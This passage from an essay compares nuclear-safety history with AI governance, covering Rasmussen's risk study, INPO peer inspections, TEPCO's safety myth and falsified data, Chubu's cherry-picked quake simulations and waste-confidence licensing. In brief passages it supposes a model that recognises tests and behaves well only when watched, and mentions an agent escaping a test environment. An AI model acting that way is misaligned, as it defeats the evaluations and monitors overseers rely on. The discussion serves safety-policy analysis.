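| Cooling and containment both fail | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 10 million years |

The last line is correct only if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose both need electricity from the same emergency generators, which fail 1 time in 500. A pipe break and a generator failure would then coincide once in 500,000 years, disabling both safeguards. The disaster would be about 20 times as frequent as the table shows, even though the analyst had the right failure rate for every pump and valve.

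In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, including systems that were supposed to back each other up. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single event disables several systems. Operators kept the core covered with water by other means, and Bodanski (2004) records no release of radioactivity.

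Analysts could greatly underestimate the risk of failure if they ignored common causes, meaning single faults that disable several components at once. In a dispute that began in 1969, General Electric put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff put it at about one in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense". A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the switches that trigger shutdown at a West German reactor.

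### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1964 Congress asked the AEC to update WASH-740, its estimate of the damage a reactor accident could cause. Because reactors had become larger, Brookhaven's new worst case was 45,000 deaths. A contractor tried to estimate the probability of a major accident, but could say only that one would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year with 1,000 reactors. Another estimate of the probability was so low that the AEC's own regulatory staff considered it useless. The AEC did not publish the update, and when Senator Mike Gravel asked for it, the agency refused and promised an entirely new study.

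The *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, was published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study with a staff of about 60. It took three years and cost $4 million. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. One table compared an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident, 1 in 5 billion, with the chance of dying in a motor accident, 1 in 4,000.

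The study's table comparing reactor accidents with other accidents counted only people who would die soon after the release. Radiation can also cause fatal cancers years later, but the study discussed those deaths separately, so a reader who looked only at the table would have missed them.

Rasmussen's team said its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about 5 in either direction. That puts the meltdown estimate between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. In 1977 the NRC asked outside scientists led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. They praised the method but reported in 1978 that they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Data on many failures were sparse, and failures with a shared cause and human mistakes were hard to quantify. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the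 executive summary, the part most people had read.

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water poured out. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed. Their training had taught them to worry about too much water in the system, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactivity escaped.

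The accident alone does not refute the estimate of 1 in 20,000. American reactors of this type had run for fewer than 500 years in total, so if the estimate was right, a meltdown by then was unlikely but possible, with a chance of at most about 2.5 percent. Insurers seem to have expected accidents more often. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers assumed a serious accident about once in 400 years of operation. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, adds that a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth than Rasmussen. But the 1981 study came after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected the accident.

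WASH-1400 was much better at finding weaknesses than at estimating the total risk. Regulators had focused on a very large pipe breaking, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. Wellock credits the team with identifying key weaknesses behind the Three Mile Island accident. The kind of valve that stuck open in that accident had also stuck open in 1977 at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, which had the same manufacturer, and operators there had cut back the cooling water too. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned of the incident.

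### Inspection by rivals

Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979 to set standards, accredit training and pass on lessons from mishaps. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant, give it a numerical grade and report directly to the company's chief executive. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with other chief executives. A manager with a poor grade has to face colleagues whose own plants might close if his has an accident.

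Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, attributes INPO's success largely to this pressure, along with confidentiality and a refusal to work on anything except nuclear safety. Ellis used to run INPO, so he is not a neutral judge. Confidentiality encourages staff to admit problems they might hide from a regulator or a victim's lawyer, but it also means the public has to rely on INPO's own account of how safe the plants are.

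INPO membership is formally voluntary, but an owner that left would lose the insurance that the NRC requires. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every owner to carry insurance for cleaning up its own site, now at least $1.06 billion. Only one insurer sells this cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners own jointly. It insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums.

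Plant owners had been partly liable for the cost of one another's accidents since 1975, but they formed no effective body to police themselves until one of them had a meltdown. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of ordinary insurance companies that covers harm to the public, was already inspecting plants before the meltdown and had not prevented it.

For years, INPO privately criticized Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without getting the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix its management. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988 INPO sent the company's board a damning assessment of the senior managers, and the chief executive and the chief operating officer soon left. Trout says INPO brought about their removal by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Peer pressure failed until INPO could combine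 it with the NRC's power to keep the plant closed.

Rivals who depend on one another's reputations may also help each other hide bad news. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence of both companies' failings began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### Did it work?

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors were producing about 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 percent for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and utility officials credited INPO with the rise.

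That figure measures output, and a plant can run constantly while a hidden fault gets worse. The starting point was also unusually low, because many reactors were closed for safety changes after the accident. Utilities later learned to run reactors longer between refuelings. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that electricity deregulation and the sale of plants to larger, specialized companies had raised output by about 10 percent. The NRC also tightened its own rules. All American nuclear utilities joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

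The accident record is better evidence that safety improved. American plants have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melting. If the risk had stayed at the 1 in 400 per reactor-year that insurers seem to have assumed, about ten cores would have melted. Either that figure was much too high or the plants became much safer, and we cannot tell from the record how much of any improvement INPO caused.

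In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was still holding back the water. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant for years and missed the damage. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded it to wait until February. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the reactor's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million.

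INPO, the NRC and the insurers all inspect the same plants, and Trout notes that their ratings tend to agree. This agreement is reassuring if each gathers its own evidence, but at Davis-Besse the inspectors relied heavily on what the plant's staff recorded and told them. False records can mislead several inspectors at once.

### Whether AI developers could police each other

AI developers share a reputation much as nuclear utilities do. Anthropic warned its investors that a serious incident at any developer could lead to sweeping regulation of them all, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety practices. Each also has a reason to do less safety work itself, because it keeps all the money or time it saves while its rivals bear part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Nuclear owners had the same incentive and overcame it only after a meltdown and under pressure from regulators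 and insurers.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford study comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power, argues that voluntary bodies can do important work because companies have the expertise and resources. It directs five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. INPO's history suggests that regulators are indispensable, since INPO needed the NRC to make membership compulsory in practice and to remove the managers at Peach Bottom.

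The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI developers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Developers already have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and Lawfare reports that every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it. Trout thinks the forum has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. Under the White House Accord, developers have agreed to hire auditors, but not to inspect one another.

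Ellis doubts that other industries can copy INPO. Utilities mostly served separate regions, so a company that helped a neighbor run its reactor better did not lose customers. They also used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets to protect. AI developers compete worldwide for the same customers. Their models have a lot in common, but the companies guard their training methods closely, and an inspector on loan from a rival would learn commercially valuable information. Agreements among competitors can also break antitrust law. An independent evaluator such as METR avoids some of these problems, though it lacks the influence of a rival chief executive whose own business is at risk.

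Insurance is also a weaker way to influence AI developers. Trout would require them to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own jointly, as nuclear plant owners do. Current policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents, and Anthropic doubts that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. Nuclear insurers had a similar problem in 1957, and Congress solved it by capping what victims could claim. A cap for AI developers would likewise leave the public to bear the largest losses, so it would be reasonable to grant one only in return for inspections with real consequences.

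The event tree shows how a developer might overestimate its own safeguards. Suppose training, testing before release and monitoring in use would each miss a dangerous model 1 time in 10. If the three fail independently, all three will miss it 1 time in 1,000. But a model that can recognize a test may behave well whenever it suspects someone is watching, and that ability could defeat all three safeguards. Nobody has the data to estimate how often this would happen. Like Rasmussen's team, developers would probably learn more by searching for such shared weaknesses than by calculating an overall probability of failure.

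Sharing reports of near misses is probably the easiest of INPO's practices for AI developers to adopt. A warning about the valve at Davis-Besse might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, and would not have given away anything a competitor could sell. A developer could likewise describe how an agent escaped a test environment without revealing how it trained the model. Other developers may be running tests with the same flaws, so they could learn from the incidents that California says OpenAI would not describe.

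## Japanese nuclear power: a safety claim that blocked improvements

For decades, Japan's electric utilities and their regulators assured the public that a severe nuclear accident could not happen there. This assurance, now called the "safety myth" in Japan, helped utilities build plants but made the plants harder to improve, because a company that added a safeguard seemed to admit that the plant had been unsafe without it.

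### Why the assurance became a trap

A Japanese utility needs a permit from the national government to build a reactor. By custom it also needs the agreement of the local mayor and the prefectural governor, although no law gives them a veto. Public consent therefore mattered almost as much as the permit, and a mayor could defend a plant more easily if he could tell voters it was simply safe.

Residents could also sue to cancel a plant's permit, as people living near the Ikata plant in western Japan did in 1973. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1992 but held that courts should judge a plant's safety review by current scientific knowledge. Opponents could therefore use evidence from the 1990s to challenge a permit from the 1970s, and a utility's own new safety measures might supply that evidence.

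A hotel that has told its guests for twenty years that the building cannot burn would have a similar problem. Sprinklers would make the guests safer, but some would ask why a fireproof building needs them, and anyone already suing the hotel would ask the same in court. A manager worried about bookings and lawsuits may decide not to install them.

### What TEPCO admitted

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down in March 2011. Critics dismissed the company's first full account of the accident as self-justification, so it set up a task force to try again. In *Fundamental Policy for the Reform of TEPCO Nuclear Power Organization*, TEPCO (2012) said it had feared "litigation risks" if it admitted that measures against severe accidents were necessary. It also feared that such measures would make host towns and the public anxious,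 give momentum to the anti-nuclear movement, and lead to demands that plants close until the work was finished.

In a longer analysis in March 2013, TEPCO added that the utilities' national federation had strongly opposed making these measures a legal requirement, partly because of the arguments in the Ikata lawsuit. The same fear affected what TEPCO learned from accidents abroad. After a flood cut off power at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, TEPCO investigated the cause but not whether a flood could do the same at its own plants, partly because it might lose a permit or face a long shutdown if it admitted the possibility.

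Still, the safety claim did not block every improvement. Between 1994 and 2002 TEPCO installed vents to relieve pressure in an accident and cables that let one reactor draw emergency power from another. The government had asked all utilities for such measures, so no single company had to explain why its own plant needed them. TEPCO then stopped adding such measures, while American and European plants continued.

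TEPCO also blamed cost, extra work, and managers who cared most about keeping reactors running, and its analysis does not show how much each reason mattered. The company had a motive to sound repentant because it wanted to restart its other reactors. But it was also facing lawsuits from evacuees, so it had little to gain by falsely claiming that fear of lawsuits had held back its safety work.

Many managers seem to have believed the assurance themselves. TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012) states that emergency training had been "merely formal" because the company assumed no severe accident would occur. On the night of the disaster, the emergency managers thought for hours that a backup cooling system at the first reactor was running when it had stopped. Many of them did not know how the system worked.

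### The inspection records of 2002

In July 2000 an employee of General Electric, which inspected reactors for TEPCO, told the industry ministry that TEPCO had hidden cracks. The ministry's nuclear safety agency gave TEPCO the informant's name, according to The Japan Times (2002). The public heard nothing until August 2002, when TEPCO and the agency disclosed 29 suspected false reports, going back to the late 1980s. In one case on TEPCO's list, the English version of an inspection report mentioned signs of cracks that the Japanese version left out.

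The agency's preliminary view was that six of the 29 cases might involve a failure to meet technical requirements, including cracks in the steel cylinders around the fuel at five reactors. It found no problem in 14 others, which it attributed to differences of opinion between TEPCO's engineers and General Electric's. So many of the hidden faults were probably harmless. Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had felt a "strong sense of responsibility" to keep plants running and thought they did not have to report problems that did not affect safety.

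Japanese rules encouraged this attitude. Until 2003, they made no allowance for small cracks in a working reactor, so reporting a harmless crack could mean a long shutdown.

TEPCO's president and several other executives resigned. According to Naoyuki Hanaoka of Nihon Fukushi University, the company had to stop all 17 of its reactors for inspection, and its customers faced a power shortage in the summer of 2003. In 2007 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn. Its reforms after the scandal did not fix the underlying problem. The 2012 task force concluded that managers had not seen the scandals as a sign of a weak safety culture, because they thought they had already achieved complete safety. A reorganization after 2002 even abolished the in-plant function that oversaw reactor safety.

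### The tsunami estimate of 2008

When TEPCO applied to build Fukushima Daiichi in 1966, it assumed that no tsunami would be higher than the one that reached that coast from Chile in 1960. In 2002 it increased its estimate of the highest possible tsunami, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and raised some pumps to match. The method assumed that no large tsunami would start in the ocean trench off Fukushima, because there was no record of one. Five months later, a government research body warned that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along that trench.

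In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated what such an earthquake would do:

| | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed in 1966 | 3.1 meters |
| Tsunami assumed from 2002 | 5.4 to 5.7 meters |
| Ground around the four oldest reactors | About 10 meters |
| TEPCO's calculation in 2008 | Up to 15.7 meters |
| Tsunami of March 2011 | About 14 to 15 meters |

That summer TEPCO looked into building a seawall, which would have cost tens of billions of yen, or several hundred million dollars. It decided it could not verify the calculation, and in June 2009 asked the civil engineers' society to study the question. In August 2010 the employee who coordinated the issue worried that waiting for the society's answer would cause more delay, and TEPCO formed a working group on protective measures. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-meter figure on March 7, 2011.

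Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment. Without power, workers could not keep the reactors cool. More than 150,000 people left their homes. TEPCO did not announce until May 24 that the cores had melted.

Asking experts to check a surprising number was reasonable, but doing nothing in the meantime was much harder to justify. According to the task force, the company's risk management committee had "only discussed tsunamis as a licensing risk", meaning that it had considered how a tsunami forecast might affect the plant's permit but not the damage a tsunami might cause.

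### Captured regulators or an unpredictable sea

Parliament appointed its own commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in July 2012, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission had found regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Another regulator had told utilities that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification. The commission also found that the nuclear safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power there, but gave TEPCO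 no specific instructions.

TEPCO defended itself by citing scientific uncertainty. Written records of tsunamis on that coast covered about 400 years, and geological evidence perhaps 1,000. This is a serious point, because if a giant tsunami strikes once in 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record has about a 67 percent chance of containing none. A record without one is therefore weak evidence that the coast is safe.

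But TEPCO acknowledged that designers could generally ignore only events rarer than once in a million years, and a 400-year record cannot show that a large tsunami is that rare. Protecting the plant also did not require a precise forecast. In 2006 a trainee at headquarters worked out what waves of various heights would do to one reactor and how to limit the damage. The company now thinks some of those ideas were useful, but nobody seriously considered them at the time. It conceded in 2013 that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing backup power might have prevented the worst of the release.

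Uncertainty explains why TEPCO could not know how high the water would rise, but not why the regulators let the company treat missing evidence as reassurance. The commission's account of the regulators' conduct is more convincing.

Japan's courts gave more weight to the uncertainty in the earthquake forecast. Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel forced three of them to stand trial for professional negligence. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, reasoning that the forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut down the plant. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025.

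In 2022 shareholders won a judgment ordering four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, then worth nearly $100 billion. The judge thought waterproofing could have been finished in time. The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in June 2025.

Evacuees won compensation from TEPCO because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay without proof of fault. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected their claims against the state, holding that a seawall built for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented. None of these rulings shows that the plant was adequately safe, since each depended on what a court could require of particular people or officials.

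### A new regulator and an old problem

Within 14 months of the accident, all of Japan's reactors had stopped. Parliament replaced the old agencies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which began work in September 2012, outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2013 the NRA made severe-accident measures compulsory and applied the new rules to existing plants. Utilities could then add safeguards with much less risk of seeming to admit that their own plants were unsafe, because every utility had to add them.

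The new regulator also refused to repeat the old assurance. When its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, announced in 2014 that two reactors met the rules, he said he would not call them safe. The NRA declined to make the final decision on restarts, which left politicians to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. By September 2026, 15 reactors had restarted, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

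The Hamaoka nuclear plant, on the coast about 200 kilometers from Tokyo, stands where seismologists expect a huge earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, closed it in 2011 at the government's request and later applied to restart two reactors. This required the company to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. In 2019, it told the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that it had simulated 20 earthquakes under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees had instead chosen the simulation they wanted, then picked 19 others to make it look average.

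Suppose honest simulations average 100 units of shaking and range from 60 to 140. An engineer who prefers 80 can pick one simulation that gives 80, run many more, and submit it with 19 others that also average 80. All 20 are genuine calculations, and a reviewer who sees only those 20 cannot tell that they were chosen to average 80. The NRA judged Chubu's estimate "generally appropriate" in 2023.

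An outside tip exposed the manipulation in February 2025, and the NRA suspended its review that December. Chubu disclosed the problem publicly in January 2026. That September, a committee of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments and had too little material to judge the other 17, Zhang (2026) reported in Chinese for Xinhua. The practice had begun by about 2012, and senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation. But top managers had harshly reprimanded the restart team over delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

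Both men resigned, and Chubu withdrew its applications. The company expects a special loss of 380 billion yen, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). In early December, Japanese media reported that the NRA's staff had placed the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year.

The Hamaoka case differs from the safety myth because Chubu was free to say that a large earthquake was possible. But a higher estimate would have required more construction and delayed the restart, which gave Chubu enough reason to cheat. The NRA treated its informant better than its predecessor had treated the informant in 2000, and it acted within ten months instead of two years. But it still depended on Chubu for the calculations, much as American inspectors had depended on the records at Davis-Besse.

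### Whether AI developers face the same trap

A developer that has told investors that advanced AI may threaten humanity, as Anthropic has, can add a safeguard without contradicting itself, because it has never promised that disaster is impossible. AI developers also replace their models every few months, and customers expect each one to be better, while a nuclear utility has to defend the safety of the same plant for forty years.

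A general warning does not protect a company that has made a specific safety claim, however. TEPCO could have said repeatedly that nuclear power was dangerous and still been unable to admit that its seawater pumps were too low. If an AI developer says that the safeguards on a model it already sells are adequate, and its engineers then propose a stronger one, customers and lawyers may ask why the model needs it. OpenAI is in roughly this position. It strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, and California accuses it of misleading the public about the earlier ones.

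American law reduces the problem by generally barring injured people from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies will not be afraid to make repairs. But the rule does not cover a memo from before the accident that shows a manager refusing an engineer's request for a better safeguard. A developer that worries about such memos may discourage people from writing them, and would then lose the warnings they contain.

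AI developers can make this problem less likely by wording their safety claims more carefully. If a developer says its safeguards are adequate, improving them later can suggest that the claim was wrong. The developer could instead state which attacks its safeguards stopped in tests, which ones got through, and when it will test again. Later improvements would then be consistent with the claim. If governments come to license AI models, they could also copy Japan's 2013 reform and require all developers to add new safeguards at the same time.

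An AI developer can run the same safety test many times with different prompts and settings, then present a favorable result as typical. An independent evaluator who receives only the selected runs is in the same position as the NRA was with Hamaoka in 2023. The evaluator should either see every run or agree with the developer, before testing starts, on how to choose the runs that count.

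## Nuclear waste: licenses that relied on a future solution

For decades, American regulators licensed nuclear reactors on the forecast that a permanent place to put the waste would exist by the time it was needed. The country still has none. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the forecast, but the utilities' licenses depended on it. The forecast is the closest precedent for AI developers' assumption that alignment will keep pace with capability.

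Uranium fuel wears out after four to six years in a reactor. By then it is so radioactive that it could give a person standing beside it a fatal dose within minutes, so workers keep it in a deep pool of water. Once it has cooled, they can move it to dry storage in large casks of concrete and steel. Experts agree that it should end up in a geologic repository, a set of tunnels deep underground, because part of it stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

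### How the forecast became part of licensing

The utilities that built the early nuclear plants expected to keep spent fuel only until it was cool enough to ship. Other companies would then reprocess it, extracting uranium and plutonium for new fuel. In 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing indefinitely because plutonium can also be used in weapons. This left the utilities with nowhere to send their spent fuel as their storage pools filled up.

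The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked the NRC to determine whether the waste could be disposed of safely, and to license no more reactors until it had an answer. The NRC refused in June 1977. It said that it "would not continue to license reactors" without reasonable confidence in eventual disposal, but that it had this confidence. That year, one of its officials told the Senate that the government aimed to have a working repository by 1985.

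In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Second Circuit upheld the NRC's refusal to make reactor licenses depend on a finding that the waste could be disposed of safely. Congress had known since at least 1959 that nobody had a permanent solution, and had let licensing continue. The court added that if the law had required such a finding, no commercial reactor would be running. It ruled only on what Congress had intended, and did not decide whether the NRC's confidence in a future solution was justified.

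A year later, a different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, took up that question in *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). Two utilities had asked to store more spent fuel in their plants' pools. One wanted to expand the pool at Vermont Yankee from 600 fuel assemblies to 2,000, without which the plant would have had to close in August 1978. The other wanted to go from 198 to 687 at Prairie Island in Minnesota. Opponents said the pools might become permanent dumps.

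The judges reasoned that Congress was relying on the NRC's assurances, so a court could ask what they were based on. The NRC had never held a proceeding to test those assurances. The court told the agency to consider whether the fuel could be moved off site by 2007 to 2009, when the two plants' licenses expired, and if not, whether it could be stored safely at the plants after that. But the court left the permissions in force, because canceling them would have effectively shut the plants.

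### From a date to "when necessary"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answered in 1984 with its Waste Confidence Decision, the first document in the collection *NRC Waste Confidence Positions*. The commission found "reasonable assurance" that deep disposal was technically feasible, that a repository would open by 2007 to 2009, and that spent fuel could stay safely at the plants for at least 30 years after their licenses expired. It admitted that the decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years.

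Every later reactor license relied on these findings. Under an accompanying rule, the environmental review for a new or renewed license did not have to consider what would happen to the fuel after the license ended. Residents who feared that the fuel would stay at the plant forever could not raise this at the plant's licensing hearing, because the NRC had already settled the question for all plants.

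The NRC's prediction was not reckless, although its date looks convenient because it matched the one the court had asked about. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the Department of Energy was to start collecting spent fuel in 1998, so the NRC had allowed about ten years for delay.

The date kept moving:

| Year of the forecast | When a repository would open | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1985 | 8 |
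| 1984 | 2007 to 2009 | 23 to 25 |
| 1990 | By 2025 | 35 |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No date |

In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state fought the plan, and Congress overrode its objection in 2002. The department applied for a license in 2008, but in 2010, under President Obama, it asked to withdraw the application.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2010) therefore assumed in its next update that Yucca Mountain would never open. It had considered promising a repository within 50 to 60 years of the end of a reactor's licensed life, which would have meant 2095 at the latest for a reactor that started in 1975 and ran for 60 years. It dropped this limit because it could not predict when the country would overcome the political and social obstacles, though it expected a repository to take 25 to 35 years after that. It found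 only that a repository would be available "when necessary", meaning before storage became unsafe. It also found that waste could be stored safely for 60 years after a reactor's license ended, up from 30 in its earlier finding.

Anyone could test the 1984 forecast by checking whether a repository had opened by 2009. The 2010 version is much harder to prove wrong, because a repository is not yet necessary as long as storage is safe, and a storage failure would come too late to be much use as a warning. The NRC promised to reconsider if it became clear that no repository would open within the 60 years, but the NRC itself would decide when that was clear.

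### The finding fails in court

Four states, an Indian tribe whose land lies near the Prairie Island plant, and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision in the D.C. Circuit and won (*State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2012).

The court's main objection was that the NRC had not examined what would happen if no repository ever opened. Federal law required the agency to weigh both the probability of a harm and its consequences, and the agency could ignore the consequences only if the probability was effectively zero. The NRC's "reasonable assurance" that a repository would open fell far short of that standard. Even if the NRC was 90 percent confident, there would still be a 1 in 10 chance that the spent fuel would stay at the plants indefinitely, and the court noted that the amount might reach 150,000 metric tons by 2050.

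The judges also rejected the NRC's evidence on storage. Some pools had leaked into groundwater, and the NRC argued that the health effects had been negligible. The court replied that those leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened, or through "sheer luck", and were weak evidence about 30 more years of storage. The NRC had also cited its own inspections, which the court took as a claim that pools would not leak because the NRC was "on duty". The agency had calculated that a pool fire was very unlikely, but had not worked out how much damage one would do.

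Two months later the NRC stopped issuing final licenses that depended on the finding, as its *In the Matter of Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Project, LLC* explained. NRC staff listed 23 applications under review or expected by September 2014, including 11 renewals that covered 19 reactors. The staff kept working on them and existing reactors kept running, so the pause cost the industry much less than a shutdown would have. But it confirmed that licensing depended on the forecast as a safety claim.

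The pause ended in October 2014, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) took effect. The rule replaced the confidence findings with a study of storage's environmental effects. According to Power Magazine, the study covered the first 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, the next 100 years, and an indefinite period in case no repository ever opened. The rule gave no date for a repository, because the agency no longer needed one to justify its licenses. Opponents still could not raise the issue at individual hearings. The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the rule.

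The NRC is now more candid, because it examines what happens if no repository is ever built, an outcome it had previously assumed would not occur. But its study assumes that somebody will look after the fuel forever. The NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, rejected that assumption, according to Beyond Nuclear (2014), a group that campaigns against nuclear power. She also pointed out that if indefinite storage does so little harm, people may ask why the country needs a repository.

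### California's opposite rule

In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a demonstrated method of permanently disposing of nuclear waste. The NRC, by contrast, allowed reactors to operate based on a forecast that a disposal method would become available. Reactors already under construction in California still opened in the 1980s.

Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court agreed in 1983 but upheld California's law because the state had given an economic reason for it. Without a disposal method, nobody could predict what the waste would cost, and a full spent-fuel pool might force a plant to close, as had nearly happened at Vermont Yankee.

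Under California's rule, delay hurt the companies that wanted to build reactors, so they had a reason to press for a solution. But the state also gave up a source of electricity that emits almost no carbon dioxide, while the waste stored elsewhere has done little known harm. The law's effect is uncertain, because American utilities ordered hardly any new reactors after the late 1970s anyway.

### The industry's defense

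Supporters of nuclear power say the waste problem is much less serious than the missed dates suggest. The American Nuclear Society's *Surface storage of used nuclear fuel* argues that if surface storage is safe and affordable, building a repository with today's technology would waste money. Technology will probably improve, and the fuel gets easier to handle as it decays. Its cesium-137, a major source of its radiation, falls by about half every 30 years.

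They also blame politics for the delay, and good evidence supports them. *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) reports that the NRC's staff concluded in January 2015 that Yucca Mountain would meet the agency's standards once the government took further steps, such as acquiring land and water rights. Congress had appropriated no money for the project since fiscal year 2010.

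But the NRC had predicted that a repository would open, not just that engineers could build one. A forecast that leaves out politics is incomplete if success depends on politics, and the fuel stays where it is regardless of why no repository opened. The defense is much stronger on storage. Temporary storage worked, so the NRC's error about the repository has so far done little harm to public health.

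The Heritage Foundation's *Obama Administration* argues that a finding of confidence had been legally unnecessary since 1982, because the Nuclear Waste Policy Act made the Department of Energy responsible for the waste. The department missed its 1998 deadline to start collecting spent fuel, and utilities sued for breach of contract. The government has since paid them billions of taxpayer dollars for storing the fuel. Those payments have not produced a repository.

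### Finland

Finland's experience suggests the problem is solvable. In 1983 its government set a timetable for the utilities to choose a site by 2000 and start burying spent fuel around 2020. The companies that produced the waste had to dispose of it at their own expense. The town of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant, could have vetoed the repository but accepted it in 2000, and parliament approved the site the following year.

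Posiva, which the utilities own, received a construction license in 2015 and has dug tunnels more than 400 meters deep. It plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters and surround them with clay. It applied for an operating license at the end of 2021, but in 2025 the regulator was still reviewing the application and Posiva had not buried any fuel. Finland was therefore at least five years late on a plan made 42 years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the American forecast went from 1985 to having no date.

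### Whether a misaligned AI can wait safely

Spent fuel is well suited to interim storage. It becomes less dangerous with time, it sits passively in its cask, and a guard with a radiation meter can tell whether the shielding works. The utility can keep selling electricity while the fuel is stored.

An AI developer could similarly store a dangerous model by switching it off. A model is a very large file of numbers, and it cannot act while nobody is running it. The main remaining danger is that someone steals the file or decides to run it. Unlike the utility, which stores a by-product, the developer would be storing its product, which earns nothing in storage. The pressure to use the model grows as competitors release equally capable ones.

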